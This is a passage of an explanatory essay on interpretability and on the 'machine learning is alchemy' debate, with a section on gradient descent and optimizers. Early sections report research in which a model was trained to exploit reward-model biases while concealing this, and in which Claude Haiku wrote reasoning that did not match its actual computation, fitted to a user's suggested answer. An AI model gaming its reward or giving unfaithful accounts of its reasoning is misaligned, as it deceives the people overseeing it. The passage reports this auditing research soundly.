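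When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact, but the answer changed to 98, as if the network had added 9 to 9. They warn against reading too much into such numbers, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 one would expect from 6 plus 6. The general finding has outside support from Nikankin and colleagues, who had already found a similar mixture of rough and exact rules by studying individual units. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately how to do them.

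Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always describe the computation that produced the answer. It was faithful when Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, since the graph contained features for the square root of 64. In another test, Haiku had to work out 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that Haiku got this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps changed to fit it. A reader who saw only the text would have taken it for a calculation. These examples show that written reasoning can be unfaithful, but not how often it is, because the researchers chose them by hand. Written reasoning is useful evidence about an answer, but it cannot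 replace a trace, because checking whether the reasoning is faithful requires a trace.

### Reading words from the middle of the network

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library that outside researchers can use to make attribution graphs of popular models whose weights are public. Claude's weights are not public, so evidence about what happens inside Claude still comes mostly from Anthropic.

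*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a simpler method, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at one point in the network into a ranked list of words. To build it, the researchers used backpropagation to measure how small changes in the residual stream at a given layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying the activations by this table, and then by the network's usual output weights, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The top words are those that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later.

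In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the copied text. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It had chosen soccer, but when they replaced the lens's "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

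The lens lists words but doesn't show how the model gets from question to answer. The part of the activations that a few lens words can express typically accounts for no more than 10% of their variation at any layer, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into the part the lens can express, about 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the first part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

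Other behaviour seems not to depend on the part that the lens can read. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an experiment with a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude answered that the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. Someone relying on the lens alone would have misjudged what determined the language of the continuation. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a similar gap in arithmetic, citing the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds.

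The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues discuss extending it to longer phrases. Its output is also mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, according to the introduction to the commentary that Anthropic invited. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These results suggest that the lens works on models other than Claude, but they don't test all the claims.

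### Full explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about what this work should aim for. Some, including Lindsey and colleagues, have the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering a network by breaking it into parts, describing each one and showing how they produce its behaviour together. Others, more pragmatically, want a partial understanding that helps with a specific task, such as finding out whether a model has acquired a goal its developers would not want.

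Circuit tracing can serve the second aim even when its account of the network is incomplete. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and not to disclose that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature linked to these biases that was active on all 100 of their short chat prompts, but on only one when they removed the chat formatting. The model had a habit of adding an unrequested verse after a poem, because reward models supposedly scored such answers higher. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew about the goal beforehand, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal would have a harder job.

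A case from the same model supports the ambitious side. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", another of the supposed preferences. The bias features contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables", but most of the influence towards chocolate came through other paths. Someone who monitored only the bias features would therefore have missed the main cause.

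The pragmatic case rests largely on effort. If hours of work on a short prompt usually fail to produce a satisfying account, it makes sense to look for a method that takes less work and is good enough for the task. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, recovers much of the same structure as theirs, though less reliably, especially in early layers. The logit lens applies the network's output weights directly to the middle layers, without averaging over prompts. For a pragmatic researcher, the new lens is worth using only where its greater reliability changes the result.

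## Rahimi and Recht's 2017 talk and LeCun's reply

Circuit tracing starts from a finished network, but Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht were more worried about how people make networks. In Matthew Hutson's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (*Science*, 2018), Rahimi distinguished a system that is a black box from "an entire field that's become a black box". This distinction is close to the one between decision opacity and training opacity.

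In December 2017 Rahimi and Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences, for a paper they had published there ten years earlier. Rahimi, who worked at Google, gave the acceptance talk, which he had written with Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They first described how their own method had worked before they knew why, and then criticised others.

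### Random features

The method is a shortcut for models called kernel machines. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two examples and returns a number measuring their similarity. With the popular Gaussian kernel, identical examples score 1, examples at distance 1 score 0.61, and examples at distance 3 score 0.01. A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing a new example with the training examples and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight.

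Kernel machines can fit very complicated patterns, but the standard training methods use the similarity of every pair of training examples, and half a million examples make 250 billion pairs. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), the paper that won the award, Rahimi and Recht wrote that training on half a million examples could take days on the most powerful workstations.

They replaced the kernel with a sum of products of random functions:

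k(x, x′) ≈ z₁(x)z₁(x′) + z₂(x)z₂(x′) + ... 

Each z is a sine or cosine wave with a random frequency. If each example is a single number and the program draws the frequency ω from the standard bell curve, the average of cos(ω(x − x′)) over all possible draws is exactly the Gaussian kernel for the examples x and x′. That cosine equals cos(ωx)cos(ωx′) + sin(ωx)sin(ωx′), so each factor depends on only one of the two examples. Suppose x and x′ are 1 apart and the program draws the frequencies 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.6. The four cosines are 0.88, 0.36, 0.96 and −0.03, and their average is 0.54. The true similarity is 0.61, and more draws would usually bring the average closer.

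The program no longer has to compare pairs of examples. It turns each example into a list of z values and fits a linear model to the lists. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its hidden weights are random, and training sets only the output weights. *How does a random kitchen sink work?* (2018) says that Rahimi and Recht needed only five lines of code to do this.

Rahimi and Recht compared this method with exact kernel machines on several standard datasets:

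| Dataset | Examples | Random frequencies | Error, random features | Error, exact kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% |

On the Adult dataset, Rahimi and Recht's method took 9 seconds, while the exact kernel machine took 7 minutes. Their method did badly on the Forest Cover dataset, a task they thought depended more on memorising examples than on smoothing between them. A second kind of random feature, which sorts examples into randomly placed bins, matched the exact machine's 2.2% error rate on Forest Cover.

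### A bound that didn't fit the results

The paper also contained a mathematical guarantee that, for any one pair of examples, the probability of the approximate similarity being wrong by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−Dε²/2), where D is the number of random frequencies. This formula requires a D of about 74,000 to be 95% sure that a single similarity is right to within 0.01. A second formula covers all pairs at once and requires a D of more than ten million for data with 21 measurements per example, like the CPU set.

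Rahimi and Recht had used 300 random features. With that many, the first formula guarantees only that a similarity will be within about 0.16 of its true value. Rahimi pointed out in the talk that by their own bound they should have needed tens of thousands of features, but a few hundred had worked.

The bound covers the worst case, so it isn't strange that fewer features were enough. The result on the CPU dataset is harder to explain, because a crude imitation of a kernel machine had a third of the real one's error. Rahimi and Recht took the real one's figure from the literature, so different tuning may account for some of the gap. Still, if the method worked because it imitated kernel machines, it shouldn't have beaten them by that much. The theorem was correct and the method was good, but the theorem didn't explain the method's success.

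It took them two more papers to find a better explanation. *Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases* (2008) looked at how well sums of random functions can approximate other functions. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008) then left kernels out entirely and bounded the quantity people care about, the expected loss on new examples. With high probability,

expected loss − best achievable loss ≤ constant × (1/√m + 1/√K)

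where m is the number of training examples and K the number of random functions. For 32,000 examples and 500 functions, the two fractions are about 0.006 and 0.045. Quadrupling the number of functions halves the second fraction and does nothing for the first, so beyond some point extra functions are wasted.

The individual similarities can be quite wrong without harming the result, because the program chooses the output weights after drawing the random functions and can compensate for a poor draw. A kernel machine is then just another method to compare against, and outperforming it isn't surprising. But the theorem still doesn't imply that 300 functions are enough, since that depends on the constant. "Best achievable" also means best within a particular class of functions, and Rahimi and Recht wrote that the most reliable way to find out whether the class was rich enough for practical use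 was to try it on real data.

### The argument of the talk

Rahimi credited this follow-up work to the "rigor police", his name for the colleagues who used to ask awkward questions at NIPS. According to a viewer's notes in the forum thread *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), he said he missed them. He then brought up the slogan that machine learning is the new electricity and said that machine learning had instead become alchemy.

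Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Alchemy produced real goods, among them metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. It also produced false theories, such as the belief that base metals could become gold, and science had to throw these out.
2. Machine learning is in a similar state. Its methods often work, but researchers don't know why, or when they will fail.
3. For a photo-sharing service, that is fine.
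4. For systems that govern health care and shape civil debate, it isn't, and people are now building such systems.
5. The field therefore needs more controlled experiments and simple theorems.

Rahimi supported the second step with three examples: a small network on which gradient descent stalls, a change in rounding that had ruined a training run, and batch normalization, which nearly everyone used though nobody could properly explain it. The fourth step moves the complaint from research habits to public safety. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes Rahimi as wanting society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

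The argument has a gap between the last two steps. A hospital could test a network thoroughly without knowing why the training method worked, so the argument needs a reason why the method should matter to the patient. Recht told Hutson in 2018 that people have to understand where failures come from to build reliable systems. That is plausible, because a test only covers the conditions that somebody thought to include. But it is an additional claim, and nothing in the story of random features supports it, since that method was just as reliable before its inventors understood it.

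### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in a Facebook post, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (2017). He said the word "alchemy" was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

LeCun agreed that understanding is good, and said that inventing new methods and tricks is another important goal. He argued that invention has almost always come before theory. By his account, the telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the airplane preceded aerodynamics, radio preceded information theory, and computers preceded computer science. He explained that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only after it has become useful.

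LeCun's other argument was historical. A loss is convex if it has the shape of a single bowl, so that gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will reach the bottom. Unlike kernel machines, neural networks don't have convex losses, and nobody could prove in general that training one would lead to a good solution. LeCun wrote that researchers had therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, in favor of methods they could prove things about. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else. His list of the methods they had wasted time on included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award. The dig had some basis, since Rahimi and Recht had begun their 2008 paper by recalling that the earliest neural networks had randomly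 connected first layers.

LeCun thought the talk was dangerous because it encouraged the same attitude. He wrote that blaming practitioners for the missing theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded its theory. He argued that anyone unhappy with the lack of understanding should work on it, as he was doing by organising workshops to interest mathematicians in deep learning.

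### Rahimi's answer and the addendum

Rahimi replied about six hours later, according to Synced, and conceded a good deal. In *Response to Yann LeCun* (2017), he wrote that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had told him to "fix it" a year earlier. He said he had found the task too big for a small group and that the talk was a plea for help. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and sped everyone up.

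Rahimi also said that the problem was more about teaching than theory. LeCun had run more experiments than almost anyone and had built an intuition from them. Newcomers had no such experience, and they saw experts discussing whole models without explaining the small parts. Rahimi wanted people with that intuition to pass it on as "simple experiments, simple theorems".

Synced reports that LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that anyone would find simple theorems about neural networks. He thought there might be none, for the same reason that there is no general formula for the motion of a fluid or of three bodies under gravity. He may well be right, but Rahimi had also asked for simple experiments. People who design ships and aircraft manage without a general formula for fluids because they have done such experiments, measuring how small models behave in tanks and wind tunnels.

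A few days later, Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the clearest statement of what they wanted. The rigour they had called for was mainly better experiments, not more mathematics. Too often, they wrote, "empirical" had come to mean beating a benchmark or trying things until something worked, whereas an experimental physicist runs controlled experiments to find out why a complex system behaves as it does. They had used "alchemy" to name a way of working that gets practical results, not as a pejorative. They wanted more effort to go into justification, with "because it worked" as the last resort, but they weren't asking anyone to invent less or slow down.

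The addendum also contains a technical argument about optimizers. Practitioners adjust a network's architecture until the usual optimizers can train it, so the architectures they keep are the ones that suit those optimizers. A better optimizer, one that lowers the training error faster, can then end up with a higher test error on them. An engineer therefore can't improve one part of the system without disturbing the other. Not understanding the parts causes this practical problem, whether or not anybody has proved a theorem.

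Rahimi and Recht corrected some of their evidence. The rounding failure turned out to be a software bug, and Rahimi had forgotten to say on stage that batch normalization works amazingly well.

The addendum may not describe the talk that people heard. Rahimi and Recht note that "experiments" came up at several central points in the talk while "theorem" and "theory" hardly appeared. But their one extended example of good practice was their own work on random features, where theorems provided the explanation, and the four colleagues they had named as the rigor police were theorists. They also contrasted alchemy with verifiable knowledge, so the audience was unlikely to hear "alchemy" as a neutral description. LeCun replied before the addendum existed, and his reading of the talk was reasonable.

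### Where they disagreed

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that LeCun ended up arguing against points Rahimi hadn't made. That is largely right. LeCun's street-light comparison is aimed at someone who says people should stop using methods they can't prove things about and who dismisses new ideas for lack of theory, but Rahimi did neither.

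Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, argued in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) that LeCun's streetlight comparison is weaker than it looks, even against that opponent. He agreed with LeCun that rigid theoretical standards should not hold back practical work. But in his view, somebody who wants to map the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where the light is good and move outwards. In his teaching, Barak uses the word "alchemy" for cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, when people designed ciphers without a theory of what made one secure.

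LeCun's account of the lost decade is harder to judge because he doesn't try to separate the causes. He lived through it, and a preference for provable methods surely played a part, but slower computers and smaller datasets also held neural networks back. Huszár accepted that reviewers had once rejected neural networks for lacking guarantees, but argued that they now rejected good ideas for lacking record-breaking results. He thought the original paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing artificial images, would be unpublishable by 2017 standards because its pictures no longer looked good enough.

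The award-winning paper itself supports LeCun's denial that the old NIPS was a better place. In a footnote, Rahimi and Recht described rerunning a rival kernel method, the Core Vector Machine, on a dataset about detecting network intrusions. With the published settings, they reproduced its error rate of 6.2%. Shuffling the training examples raised the error rate to 18%, and changing one hyperparameter by 15% instead raised it to 49%. So a method from the respectable, provable side of the field could be as brittle as anything Rahimi complained about in 2017. The shuffling test, which requires no theory, is also a good example of what he was asking for.

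Yiran Chen of Duke University told Synced that LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions hardly conflicted, since Rahimi wanted more theory and LeCun said it could come later. The positions do seem compatible for research in general, because both men wanted more understanding and thought it fine to invent methods before understanding them.

LeCun never said that he agreed with Rahimi about high-stakes use, and his reply does not mention health care or civil debate, the cases for which Rahimi had said alchemy wasn't good enough. He came closest to the subject in 2018, when he told Hutson that moving too much effort from new techniques to basic understanding could slow innovation and discourage people from adopting AI. LeCun saw slower adoption as a drawback, but Rahimi might have thought it right for a hospital, at least until somebody had done the experiments.

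Huszár's position falls between the two. He accepted methods that nobody could justify in theory, but he objected to sloppy evaluation. Getting a new method to work takes many attempts, and researchers tend to report the best one, so the published evidence is weaker than it looks. He also objected to ignoring theory once it exists. He had found theoretical problems in two popular techniques, and reviewers told him that both worked fine in practice. He wrote that "we have a problem" if a method works for a different reason from the one its inventors gave.

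### Telescopes, steam engines and airplanes

LeCun's historical examples are correct about the order of events. Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. The early steam engine is therefore a counterexample to a claim by Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist who attacked the comparison in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* (2023). Gilbert said that engineering of this type had been built on natural science, so its mechanisms were well understood.

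But the fact that inventions often came before the theory behind them settles little about health care. Astronomers used telescopes before they had a full theory of lenses, and nobody got hurt as a result. The steam engine is a better test because people relied on it for decades despite deadly boiler explosions. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often that in the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst small boilers on purpose and measured the strength of iron plates. They also ruled out a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. In 1852 Congress passed a law that required inspections and pressure tests. But the explosions continued, and more than a thousand people died when the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi in 1865.

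The people who wanted safer boilers ran controlled experiments on small versions of what was failing, and ruled out a false explanation along the way. They did this without waiting for a grand theory or settling for "it works". Thermodynamics had little to do with making boilers safer, because it explains how much work an engine can get out of heat but not when a riveted plate will tear.

The airplane is a similar example. In 1901, Orville and Wilbur Wright found that the published figures for lift did not fit the behaviour of their gliders, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small model wings. They flew in 1903, before there was a satisfactory theory of how much lift a wing produces. LeCun could cite them as proof that engineers can succeed without the theory, while Rahimi could cite them as people who refused to trust the folklore of their field and measured one thing at a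 time.

LeCun's examples therefore support his view that theory need not come before use, but they don't justify going without careful experiments once an invention can kill people. In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht had asked above all for experiments.

Gilbert had a better point about size. Engineers can predict how a dam will behave on a stream or a large river because the same theory covers both. He said that large language models, by contrast, are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". That is too strong, given what researchers have since traced inside such models, but people who test a small network do need a reason to think a large one will behave the same way. The Wrights had a similar worry about their model wings.

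### What became of the word

The talk got a 40-second ovation, Hutson reports, and several well-known researchers took Rahimi's side. François Chollet, then at Google, spoke of "folklore and magic spells", and gave the example of people who swear by one way of setting the learning rate without knowing why it should be better than another. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind blamed competitive testing, because a paper that beats a benchmark is more likely to get published than one that explains how a program works. LeCun still disagreed. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." Recht said the field needed both methodical and adventurous research.

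Much of the press coverage left out the qualifications. Synced presented the complaint as being about why a model gives a particular output, the problem Rahimi was trying to keep separate. Live Science told readers in the headline of *Google AI Expert* that machine learning was "no better than alchemy", although Rahimi had said that alchemy was fine for some purposes.

LeCun returned to the dispute in a talk called *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*. He gave it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a panel that the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora convened to discuss the alchemy charge. He linked to the talk in 2023, when the argument resumed. According to VentureBeat, he found it funny that people who think theory has magical properties dismiss real engineering and empirical science as alchemy. He was still answering people who want theory, and did not address the request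 for better experiments made in the addendum six years earlier.

By then some of the field's leaders were openly using the word. The computer scientist Zico Kolter gave a 2024 keynote called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, had said in a May 2023 talk that one could think of training a neural network as "maybe alchemy". He said that OpenAI had not built ChatGPT itself, only a process that builds it, and that one could study the mysterious result for years. Rahimi had complained that people don't understand the training process, but Sutskever was mostly talking about what it produces, so he had moved the word from training opacity to decision opacity.

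## The two-layer network on which gradient descent stalls

The main technical example in the 2017 talk was a two-layer linear network, about the simplest network with a hidden layer that one could train. Gradient descent made fast progress at first, then slowed almost to a halt before reaching a perfect solution that Rahimi and Recht knew existed.

### The exhibit

The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₂, then multiplies the result by a second matrix, W₁. The correct output is Ax, where A is a fixed matrix, so training has to find two matrices whose product is A. *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, the notebook Rahimi and Recht published with their addendum, trains a network with 6 inputs, 6 hidden units and 10 outputs on 1,000 random examples. The inputs are white noise, meaning that the six measurements are uncorrelated and equally spread out, so the average loss is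 the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A.

The difficulty comes from the matrix A. Any matrix acts on its inputs by rotating them, stretching or shrinking them by a separate factor along each of several perpendicular directions, and rotating them again. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and a component is one of the directions together with its factor. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has singular values of 2 and 0.5 and a condition number of 4. A badly conditioned matrix has a very large condition number, so some of its components have much smaller singular values than others.

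Rahimi and Recht tried plain gradient descent and Adam at four learning rates each, for up to 3,000 steps. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but didn't reach zero. They got similar curves when they minimised the exact expected loss, which has no sampling noise, so more data wouldn't help.

Levenberg-Marquardt, an older optimizer, kept reducing the loss on the same problem. At each step it approximates the network as linear around the current weights and solves for the change in all the weights at once that would minimise the approximation's squared error. It then moves in that direction, usually with a damping term that shortens the step where the approximation is poor. The notebook's version omits the damping and takes a fixed fraction of the full step, either a twentieth or a fifth. As long as the approximation is good, taking a fifth of the full step removes a fifth of the remaining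 error in every component, however small, so 50 steps cut the loss by a factor of about five billion.

In the talk, Rahimi gave A's condition number as 10²⁰. A colleague thought that seemed high, and Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that 10⁵ gives similar behaviour. The notebook's code suggests why. It builds A from ten rows of random numbers and multiplies each row by one of ten evenly spaced factors between 1 and a value set by the intended condition number. With even spacing, nine of the ten factors are always within a factor of nine of each other, whether the intended number is 10⁵ or 10²⁰. A has only six columns, so those nine rows largely determine its condition number, which is probably in the tens or hundreds. Gradient descent therefore stalls even without a condition number of 10⁵. If the talk's example used the same code, the correction hardly changed the matrix,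 apart perhaps from its overall size.

### Why the small components take so long

Four years earlier, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had published an explanation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which works out how gradient descent behaves on this kind of network.

Take one component of A, with singular value s. The first layer carries this component with some strength a and the second with strength b, so the network as a whole has it at strength u = ab. Training has to bring u to s. For small learning rates, the two strengths change as follows:

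τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts passes through the training data, with one gradient step per pass, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each layer changes at a speed equal to the remaining error times the strength of the other layer. If both strengths are small, both layers barely move, even when u is almost entirely wrong. If the starting weights are balanced, so that a = b, the two equations combine into one:

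τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The time to get from a starting strength u₀ to a later strength u₁ is then

t = (τ/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

To go from 1% of s to 99% of s takes about 4.6τ/s. With a learning rate of 0.01, τ is 100, which gives these figures:

| Singular value s | Steps, two layers | Steps, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 460,000 | 460 |

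After 3,000 steps, the component with s = 1 is fully learned, while the one with s = 0.001 has risen only from 1% to 1.06% of its target. The loss drops steeply and then flattens as if learning had ended.

The last column is for a network with a single matrix W in place of the product. Its strength v in each component follows τ dv/dt = s − v. No second layer multiplies the error, so the gap between v and s shrinks by the same percentage at each step, whatever the value of s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) make the same comparison in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* and find that the one-layer network lacks the 1/s delay.

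This contrast depends on whitened inputs. Grosse shows in *A Toy Model* that for a single linear layer, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number of the loss's curvature (how quickly its slope changes in each direction), and that this curvature depends only on the inputs. If one input were in metres and another in millimetres, the one-layer network would stall too. Whitening fixes this completely for one layer but not for two, because each layer's curvature also depends on the other's current weights.

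According to *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), extra linear layers can speed up gradient descent considerably on some simple regression problems, because they make it favour directions in which it has already moved. In this section's two-layer network, the same preference makes gradient descent slow to learn a small component.

The formula fits the notebook only roughly, because it assumes balanced starting weights and components that don't interfere with each other, while the notebook draws its starting weights from a standard normal distribution. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, and a nonlinear network on the same task. They found that the formula approximated both reasonably well, but warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

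A linear network like this one also has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Apart from the best solutions, the slope is zero only at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some direction. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* proves that, with whitened data, gradient descent reaches the best solution at a steady percentage rate if the hidden layers are wide enough, the starting weights are roughly balanced, and the starting loss is lower than that of any solution with a component missing. This last condition is hard to meet when A is badly conditioned. Leaving out a component with s = 0.001 adds only s², or 0.000001, to the loss, so the network would have to start very close to the best solution.

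### What the example proves

A component's share of the loss grows with the square of its singular value. At a condition number of 10⁵, the smallest component contributes about 10⁻¹⁰ as much as the largest. An engineer training an image classifier would stop long before errors that small mattered, because mislabelled pictures alone would cause much larger ones. At a condition number of 100, the ratio is one in 10,000, which is still small but fits better with a loss that fell by a few orders of magnitude. The example is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent fails at the tasks people use it for.

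Errors that add little to the loss can still matter. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict fifty outcomes, one of which is a rare drug reaction that adds almost nothing to the average loss. The network could finish training without learning to predict the reaction, and the loss curve would look the same as if it had. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but a different optimizer or a differently weighted loss might.

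The experiment is awkward for Rahimi and Recht as evidence that training is opaque, because researchers could already explain it. It better supports Rahimi's later complaint about teaching, because most people who used gradient descent every day had probably never seen this simple experiment or the simple theorem behind it. Simon and colleagues now list deep linear networks among the settings that theorists can solve.

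Engineers also can't simply switch to Levenberg-Marquardt. The toy network has 96 weights, and a computer can easily solve for all of them at once. For the 101,770 parameters of the digit classifier described earlier, a full table of how each pair of parameters interacts would have more than ten billion entries. Even if the table were manageable, a faster optimizer could do worse on architectures selected to suit gradient descent, as the addendum warned. In *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale Freeness and Relaxed Smoothness*, Orabona raises a similar possibility about Adam, which may look like the best optimizer because people only keep architectures on which it works. If he is right, the results of comparing optimizers on a popular architecture depend partly on which optimizer its designers used.

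### Rounding and the order of addition

The talk also gave three examples of training runs that changed drastically because of tiny numerical differences. One was the rounding failure that turned out to be a software bug, and the cause was a setting in Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradients:

new average = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

Adam then divides the parameter's step by the square root of this average. The usual value of β₂ is 0.999. A number format with only eight significant binary digits can't store 0.999, because the nearest values it has are about 0.996 and 1. Cutting off the extra digits gives 0.996, which works, but rounding to the nearest value gives 1. The average then stays at its starting value of zero, and Adam divides by zero. This failure comes from how β₂ is rounded, so it isn't evidence about gradient descent.

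Rahimi and Recht stood by the other two examples, which came from reports by users of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. In both, changing the order in which the computer added numbers led gradient descent to a very different solution. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip may add thousands of terms in whatever order they become ready.

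This is a common problem. Warden (2022), in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, points out that any calculation can change the end result, and that some standard software doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Engineers can usually make its results repeatable, but training then becomes much slower.

Both runs may have the same test error even if they reach different solutions. But like the two students' digit classifiers, the networks can disagree about a particular case, and here the only reason may be the order in which a chip added some numbers.

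### Adam, Shampoo and Muon

Most teams that train large models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, so a parameter with gradients around 100 and one with gradients around 0.1 can take steps of similar length. This helps when the small gradients belong to particular parameters. But in the two-layer network, each component is spread over many weights and each weight contributes to many components, so Adam can equalise step sizes across weights without equalising them across components.

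For each weight matrix, Shampoo keeps one running table of how the gradients in different rows vary together and another for the columns, and multiplies the gradient by an inverse root of each. This evens out the scale of the update along directions that combine several weights, but storing the tables and computing their roots takes a lot of memory and computation for large matrices.

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, gets a similar effect with less bookkeeping. For each weight matrix, it:

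1. adds the current gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, to get a matrix B;
2. changes all of B's singular values to roughly 1, while keeping their directions;
3. subtracts the result, times the learning rate, from the weights.

Suppose B has singular values of 1 and 0.001. Gradient descent with momentum would move a thousand times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. Computing the singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Each round of the classical form replaces every singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³ at the same time. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

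If Shampoo used only the current gradient, its two inverse roots would cancel the singular values and leave exactly Muon's update. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that Muon doesn't keep Adam's running average of squared gradients, so it takes less memory. Adam is still used alongside Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes the standard practice of using Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters, such as the biases.

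*Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) cites a February 2025 result in which Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. The paper's author had at first been sceptical of Muon, partly because it is harder than Adam to split across many chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Muon to pretrain DeepSeek-V4.

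### Why Muon helps

The exhibit suggests an obvious answer, that Muon doesn't leave the small components behind. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, proved this for a closely related problem, in which a matrix times its transpose (its mirror image) has to equal a given target. They analysed a simplified Muon without momentum and found that the number of steps doesn't depend on the condition number. In one version of the theorem, with a learning rate that halves at every step, 51 steps are enough to reduce the error to a ten-billionth of the largest singular value. For gradient descent, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the condition number. The same is true of SignGD, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. For some targets with a condition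 number of 10⁵, SignGD needs about 25,000 steps or more.

Six months later, an experiment in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) gave different results. It compared Muon, AdamW, SignGD and plain gradient descent on the same kind of problem, using the best of 25 learning rates for each. At a condition number of 125, gradient descent and AdamW both reached a relative error of about 10⁻⁹, much lower than Muon's. At 625, gradient descent stalled at 0.13, much as in the talk, while AdamW reached about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and Muon 9 × 10⁻⁵. Muon did clearly better than AdamW in most of the tests where the two factors could not contain negative numbers.

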